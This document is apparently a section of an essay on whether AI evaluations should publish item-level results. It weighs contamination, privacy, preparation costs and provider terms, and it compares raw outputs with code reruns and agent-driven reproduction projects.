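The objection that releasing raw results exposes test questions is weaker for benchmarks like MMLU, whose questions are already public. It is serious for secret questions, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* lists some safeguards. Researchers can withhold part of the test, restrict the files to verified users, or publish them after a fixed delay. All of these make the results harder to check, and after a long delay people may no longer use the model.

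*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) shows how withholding can work. It tests whether a language model correctly reports that it has completed a quest in a text adventure game. Bronder published the logs of the games behind the results but kept other games secret for future tests.

Many analyses, such as paired comparisons, need only item identifiers and scores, which a team can release even if the test is secret. With only this data, though, readers couldn't spot a wrong answer key or a badly worded question.

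The position paper also argues that openness helps against contamination, because developers can remove known test items from their training data and outsiders can search the item-level results for signs of memorisation. Removal depends on developers wanting to do it, but outsiders can search without the developers' help if they can test the model or have its outputs.

### The work of preparing files

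Releasing raw results also burdens authors. The position paper argues that the outputs already exist, so nobody has to run the model again. Authors still have to convert the files to a common format, check them and upload them. Batzner and colleagues provide tools that automatically convert the logs of three widely used test programs.

Text results are rarely too large to release. Bronder's logs cover more than 500 games and compress to 47 megabytes. Preparing the release took more effort, because Bronder checked the public files for passwords and other secrets, read the terms of three model providers and wrote instructions for recomputing each table. A study with a plain table of right and wrong answers would need much less preparation.

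To pool results from many teams, someone also has to coordinate contributors, fill gaps and pay for storage for as long as the archive exists. The position paper acknowledges that this takes sustained effort from the research community, so individual authors can't be expected to take it on.

### Private data and providers' terms

Burnell and colleagues accept that privacy sometimes rules out a release. A medical system's outputs, for example, may describe identifiable patients. But they point out that psychology and medicine have made progress on sharing despite considerable privacy problems, and they expect that most AI results could be public.

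Leaving out the inputs often helps when privacy or licensing is the obstacle. A hospital could publish a random identifier and a score for each scan without publishing the scan, if the remaining columns do not identify anyone. If a licence forbids copying a benchmark's questions, authors can release the outputs with item identifiers, and readers who have the benchmark can match each output to its question.

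Researchers who test commercial language models may also be unsure whether they are allowed to publish the models' answers. Bronder read the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and z.ai in July 2026 and understood that all three leave ownership of the outputs with the user and that none forbids publishing them as research data. However, z.ai restricts the use of its models' outputs for training other models. Bronder released the logs under a licence that allows almost any use, so the files from z.ai's model carry a notice about this restriction. Bronder's reading is not legal advice, and providers can change their terms, but it suggests that a general worry about permission is not a good reason to withhold results.

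### Can readers run the code instead?

Some researchers consider raw results unnecessary if the code is public, because anyone who doubts a result can repeat the experiment. Recht's preferred norm of openness about code, data and models fits this view.

An older replication study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024), partly supports it. The researchers selected 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and allowed up to 40 hours of work on each. They ruled out eight because they could not get the data or the hardware. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared code and data (86%), compared with five of the 15 that shared only data (33%). The sample is small, and a gap at least this large would arise about 6% of the time even if sharing code made no difference.

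The 86% also includes a paper for which they completed only one of ten experiments. Their results for the seven papers with code add up to the following counts.

| Outcome | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Identical results | 9 |
| Different results, same conclusion | 11 |
| Results that contradicted the paper | 25 |
| Not completed | 45 |

One paper accounted for 24 of the 25 contradictions. A reader who only wants to know whether a conclusion holds can count the first two rows as successes. But comparing a new system with the original one on each item requires the original outputs, which at most nine of the 90 reruns could have supplied.

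Authors share code far more often than they used to, but it is frequently incomplete. In the audit by Iversen and colleagues, 87 of the 100 NeurIPS papers had code, but the language model found the code behind every result it traced in only 8% of the papers. Readers of the other papers would have to write some of the missing code themselves or guess how the authors produced a number.

Even when a paper's code is complete, running it produces new results, which may differ from the old ones. Bronder had a language model play each of four games ten times with the same settings, and the outcome varied in three of them. The stored logs also showed a measurement error. In one game the model wrote "But I do not halt yet", and the software recorded this as a decision to stop, with the quest complete and a confidence of 0.75. A rerun would have produced different messages, so it could not have shown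 that this result was wrong.

### Reruns by AI agents

AI agents have made repeating experiments much less laborious. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, invited volunteers to reproduce papers from ICML 2026 with coding agents. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. One person working full time would have needed more than 40 years at 40 hours per paper, the limit that Gundersen and colleagues set.

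An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and rated 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers it marked at least one claim as false or contested. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because the authors had not released everything or the participants had tested the claim only on a small scale.

Raw results would not have shown some of the problems that participants found, such as an error in a theorem and a program that optimised a different quantity from the one in the paper's theory. By the time of the report, authors had confirmed several findings and begun to correct their papers. However, some of the supposed refutations were wrong, and Abid argues that people still need to supervise the agents.

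Independent teams reached conflicting results for 242 of the papers. The authors' original outputs could help settle such disputes, because each team could look for the first item on which its results differ from the originals. Without those outputs, a third rerun may add another result without resolving the conflict.

*Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes a more controlled test, in which a coding agent made twelve attempts to replicate four papers. The agent completed every attempt and matched all 158 results it set out to check, but the attempts differed in how closely their numbers agreed with the paper. An agent can therefore repeat an experiment reliably without recovering the exact values that a paired comparison requires.

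Agents also do little to reduce the price of computing. SAI, a company that reviews research with AI agents, audited the 168 papers that ICML 2026 had selected for talks. It estimated that a full rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median paper, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese press report. For 17 papers it would cost more than $100,000, and for the most expensive one nearly $2.2 million. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants. Participants could also spend their own money, but most full-scale reruns were clearly too expensive for them.

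SAI's agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers, and more than 40% in 34. 机器之心 puts the number of completed reproductions at 105, while *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) counts 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, so the share above 80% is 8% or 9%. The other papers were not necessarily wrong, because SAI did not run some experiments, stopped some early and lacked the hardware for others. The median paper had 28 to 30% of its claims reproduced, or 42 to 50% when those experiments were left out.

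Two of SAI's examples show that different kinds of release can reveal different problems. One paper claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but 6.31% were trained in the released model. Raw results would probably not have exposed this discrepancy. Another paper included a table of scores from a judge model, a language model that grades other models' answers, but the released code contained neither the judge nor a program that could produce the table. The judge's individual scores would at least have let readers check the arithmetic.

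Four of the papers relied on models that have since gone offline, so those experiments cannot be reproduced exactly. If the authors did not keep the outputs, the evidence for those results is gone.

### What could make release normal

Burnell and colleagues want journals and conferences to include per-item results in their reporting guidelines. Gundersen and colleagues propose a stricter rule for code and data, which authors would have to share unless they could justify an exception. They suggest that conferences might reject papers before review if the reasons given for not sharing are poor.

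The history of code sharing suggests that such norms can change. In the 2013–2016 survey, 8% of papers shared their code, compared with 87% in the NeurIPS 2025 audit. Conferences introduced checklists in between, mostly without requiring code. The checklists may have contributed to the increase, but other changes may have too, and the two samples differ.

Code sharing also shows that a loosely worded rule can fall short, because a paper can release code and still omit the parts that produced its main table. A rule about raw results should therefore specify what a complete release contains, such as the score of every run and the output on every test item behind the main results. Reviewers could then check a sample of the files against the table, which takes far less work than repeating the experiment.

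Funding agencies could make release a condition of their grants, as Burnell and colleagues also suggest. This would cover grant-funded researchers whatever conference they submit to, but not companies that pay for their own research. Burnell and colleagues say other disciplines have used similar requirements and incentives, but give no figures for how well they worked. The CONSORT checklist made reports of clinical trials more complete, but a more complete report does not necessarily include the trial's data.

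Other proposals try to give authors more credit. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving each set of results a permanent identifier that other researchers can cite. Bronder did this by depositing the logs in Zenodo, a public research archive. Batzner and colleagues offer co-authorship to people who make significant contributions to their repository. Both ideas address the fear of being scooped, since the original team gets some recognition when others use its results. There is no good evidence yet that either leads more authors to release their files. Batzner and colleagues' repository had received over a hundred data contributions by May 2026, but it also accepts scores copied from leaderboards.

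Shared archives make files easier to find and combine, but they depend on voluntary contributions, which tend to favour famous models. In the repository that Batzner and colleagues built, five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently tested models.

Conferences can also reward people who check published work. *MLRC 2026* (Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, 2026) announces 16 accepted papers for the challenge's first year as an official NeurIPS track. That is very few for a conference of that size, and the track rewards reproductions, not the release of results. Still, researchers can use a paper's original outputs when they try to reproduce it, and authors may be more willing to prepare files that somebody will read.

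The easiest requirement to introduce would be a list of the scores from every run, which for methods A and B means 20 numbers. The list takes minutes to prepare and contains no test questions, patient records or model outputs, so contamination, privacy and providers' terms are not obstacles. Per-item results require more work and more exceptions, but a conference could ask for them at the same time and let authors explain what they had to leave out.
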